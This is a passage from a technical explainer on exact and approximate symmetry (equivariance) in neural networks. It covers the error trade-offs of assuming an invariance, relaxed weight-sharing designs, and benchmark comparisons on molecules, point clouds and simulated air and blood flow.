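| Least squares, weights averaged afterwards | 0.26σ² |
| One shared weight from the start | 0.05σ² |

Least squares estimates the weight of the smaller input badly, but this matters little because that input hardly varies. Averaging the two weights passes half of this error to the larger input's weight, where it matters a lot. Fitting one shared weight, or training on every swapped copy, avoids the problem. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this always helps when there are clearly more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights.

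Assuming an invariance can increase error when a model has more weights than training examples. Such a model fits the noise in its training labels as well as the signal, which does less damage if the noise is spread over many unimportant directions in the space of weights. Suppose the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, each of which mixes an invariant feature with a non-invariant one. A model trained without augmentation already learns these few directions well, so augmentation helps little. But augmentation also removes all the non-invariant directions, leaving fewer over which to spread the noise, so the error rises.

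Assuming an invariance can do harm even when the data have that symmetry. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 5,000 equally variable features, of which 1,100 are invariant, and the noise is as strong as the signal. The formula for regression without a penalty gives the invariant model ten times the error of always predicting zero, while the ordinary model does about as well as predicting zero. The invariant model's error is so large because the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples, and a suitable penalty on large weights would prevent it.

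### When the invariance is only approximate

Treating an approximate invariance as exact adds a small permanent error but removes a larger one that shrinks with more data. If the true weights in the earlier linear function of 20 inputs are almost equal, giving all inputs the same weight adds an error of, say, 0.05σ² however many examples there are.

| Examples | Separate weights | Averaged weights |
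|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.20σ² | 0.06σ² |
| 401 | 0.053σ² | 0.053σ² |
| 2,021 | 0.010σ² | 0.051σ² |

The wrong assumption helps with fewer than about 400 examples and hurts with more. *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (Huang, Levie and Villar, 2023) derives a formula of this kind for permutations of the nodes of a fixed graph, such as the joints of a human skeleton. Standard graph networks treat all nodes alike, but a skeleton has far fewer symmetries. Swapping its left and right joints preserves its structure, while swapping a knee and a wrist does not. In theory and in experiments on filling in images, predicting traffic and estimating human poses, the best choice was a symmetry group larger than the graph's own but smaller than the group of all permutations.

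Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, proved a more general version. Let λ be the share of the group's transformations that the model respects. For a group such as the shifts around a ring, and leaving out terms without λ, their bound on the error has the form

$$(C\lambda)^2 + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}},$$

where n is the number of examples and C and C₁ are constants. The first term grows with λ because a more symmetric model fits the target less well. The second falls with λ because a smaller class of functions needs less data. For the values in their illustration, C = C₁ = 0.04 and a million examples, the sum is smallest when the model respects about 13% of the group. With a hundred times as much data, the best share falls to about 5%. These numbers minimise an upper bound, so the best share for a real network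 could be quite different, and the theorem doesn't cover the group of all permutations.

Exact symmetry can also force errors on particular inputs. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) proves that if the target breaks a symmetry by some amount, every exactly symmetric model is wrong by at least half that amount on some input. For example, if two inputs related by the symmetry have the answers 1 and 3, a model that must give both the same answer is off by at least 1 on one of them.

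Assuming a symmetry that the target breaks can still help if the test data include transformations not seen in training. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained networks on a limited range of rotations and tested them on all rotations. It varied the amount of data and how badly the target broke the symmetry, and the equivariant network had the lower error in at least 24 of 25 combinations. Where the symmetry was most broken, however, the differences were no larger than those between runs with different random initialisations.

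### Networks that can depart from the symmetry

A relaxed network favours a symmetry without guaranteeing it. Marc Finzi and colleagues published a design of this kind in 2021 that adds an unconstrained layer alongside each equivariant layer and discourages the network from using the unconstrained one. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) points out the drawback that the unconstrained layer can also represent equivariant functions, so the two layers are partly redundant.

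Wang, Walters and Yu instead relax weight sharing, extending a method that Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues had used for shifts. A layer has a few filters, and each position mixes them in its own proportions. With the filters (1,2) and (2,1), for instance, the top of an image could use mostly the first and the bottom mostly the second. For a 32 by 32 grid with one channel, three 3 by 3 filters and their mixing proportions take 3,099 weights, compared with 9 for a convolution and 9,216 for a locally connected layer. A penalty keeps the proportions similar across positions unless varying them fits the data better. If the proportions are the same at every position, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

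Relaxed networks suit physical systems, because the laws of motion are symmetric while obstacles, uneven materials and outside forces are not. On simulated smoke and measured jets of gas, they predicted the flow better than both strictly symmetric networks and networks with no built-in bias towards symmetry. The learned proportions also show where the data break the symmetry. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) used them to detect turbulence that behaves differently in different places.

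Strides can also accidentally make a rotation-equivariant network only approximately equivariant, much as they break shift invariance. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) showed that changing the image size by one pixel can be enough to cause this. The resulting networks matched or beat exactly equivariant ones when the training data had a different symmetry from the network, but did significantly worse on orientations missing from training.

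Some recent designs relax a symmetry even though it is correct. Requiring every layer to be equivariant can reduce what a network of a given size can compute. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation via the Lens of Expressive Power* (2025) proves that, for invariant targets and symmetric data, a network |G| times larger makes up for this loss, where |G| is the size of the symmetry group. The constraint can also make training harder. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns how far each layer should depart from the symmetry, and guarantees that the departure shrinks to zero if the data are fully symmetric. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) uses position information to loosen the constraint during training, then restores exact equivariance. Its networks did at least as well as strictly equivariant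 ones.

### Comparisons on molecules, shapes and flows

Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, built a network for point clouds whose symmetries they could switch on and off. One version used only the relative positions of points, which made it shift-equivariant. Adding each point's absolute coordinates as input, as CoordConv does for pixels, removed the guarantee of shift equivariance.

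| Task and measure | Shift-equivariant | With absolute coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting dipole moments, error | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Generating molecules, share that are stable | 81.6% | 78.5% |
| Labelling the parts of aligned objects, overlap with true parts | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Generating aligned objects, how often a classifier tells them from real ones (50% is ideal) | 65.8% | 62.3% |
| Predicting human motion, error | 5.56 | 6.24 |

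Coordinates clearly helped only when generating aligned objects, where each part belongs in a particular place. They hurt when generating molecules and predicting motion, where absolute position means little. The other two differences were within the variation between runs.

The results for rotations were similar. The rotation-equivariant network scored 84.3% at labelling the parts of aligned objects, slightly below the 85.2% of the network with only shift equivariance. Adding the objects' orientation as an input that rotates with them raised the rotation-equivariant network's score to 85.4%. When the objects were randomly rotated, this version still scored 85.4%, while the shift-equivariant network fell to 31.6%. On molecules, rotation equivariance halved the error in the dipole moment, although each pass through the data took about ten times as long. Making the less constrained networks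 wider did not close the gap.

The largest differences between domains come from *Symmetry in the Wild* (Rygiel, Suk and colleagues, 2026), which trained large transformers to replace slow simulations of air and blood flow. It compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. The table gives the error in predicted velocity, as a percentage of the true values, on test data in their original orientation.

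| Flow | Ordinary | Ordinary, trained with rotated copies | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air around cars | 1.31 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Blood in artificial coronary arteries | 2.02 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Blood in brain aneurysms | 25.5 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| Blood in aortic aneurysms | 57.5 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

Every car in the dataset faces the same way, with the wind coming from the same direction. The ordinary network can learn this direction once, while the equivariant one has to infer it from the shape of each car. Rotating the training cars by at most 5 degrees raised the ordinary network's error from 1.31 to 1.58. But without rotated training data, its error rose to 10.5 on test cars rotated by up to 5 degrees, and to 147 on test cars facing any direction.

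Blood vessels vary more in shape than cars, and their orientation is little help in predicting the flow. The equivariant network did best on all three collections, including two in which the vessels' inlets were aligned. It did best even on the brain aneurysms, with about 8,500 training shapes, so building in the symmetry still helped when the dataset was fairly large. Rygiel and colleagues tested one family of architectures with fixed flow conditions, and they offer no rule for predicting which problems will behave like the cars.
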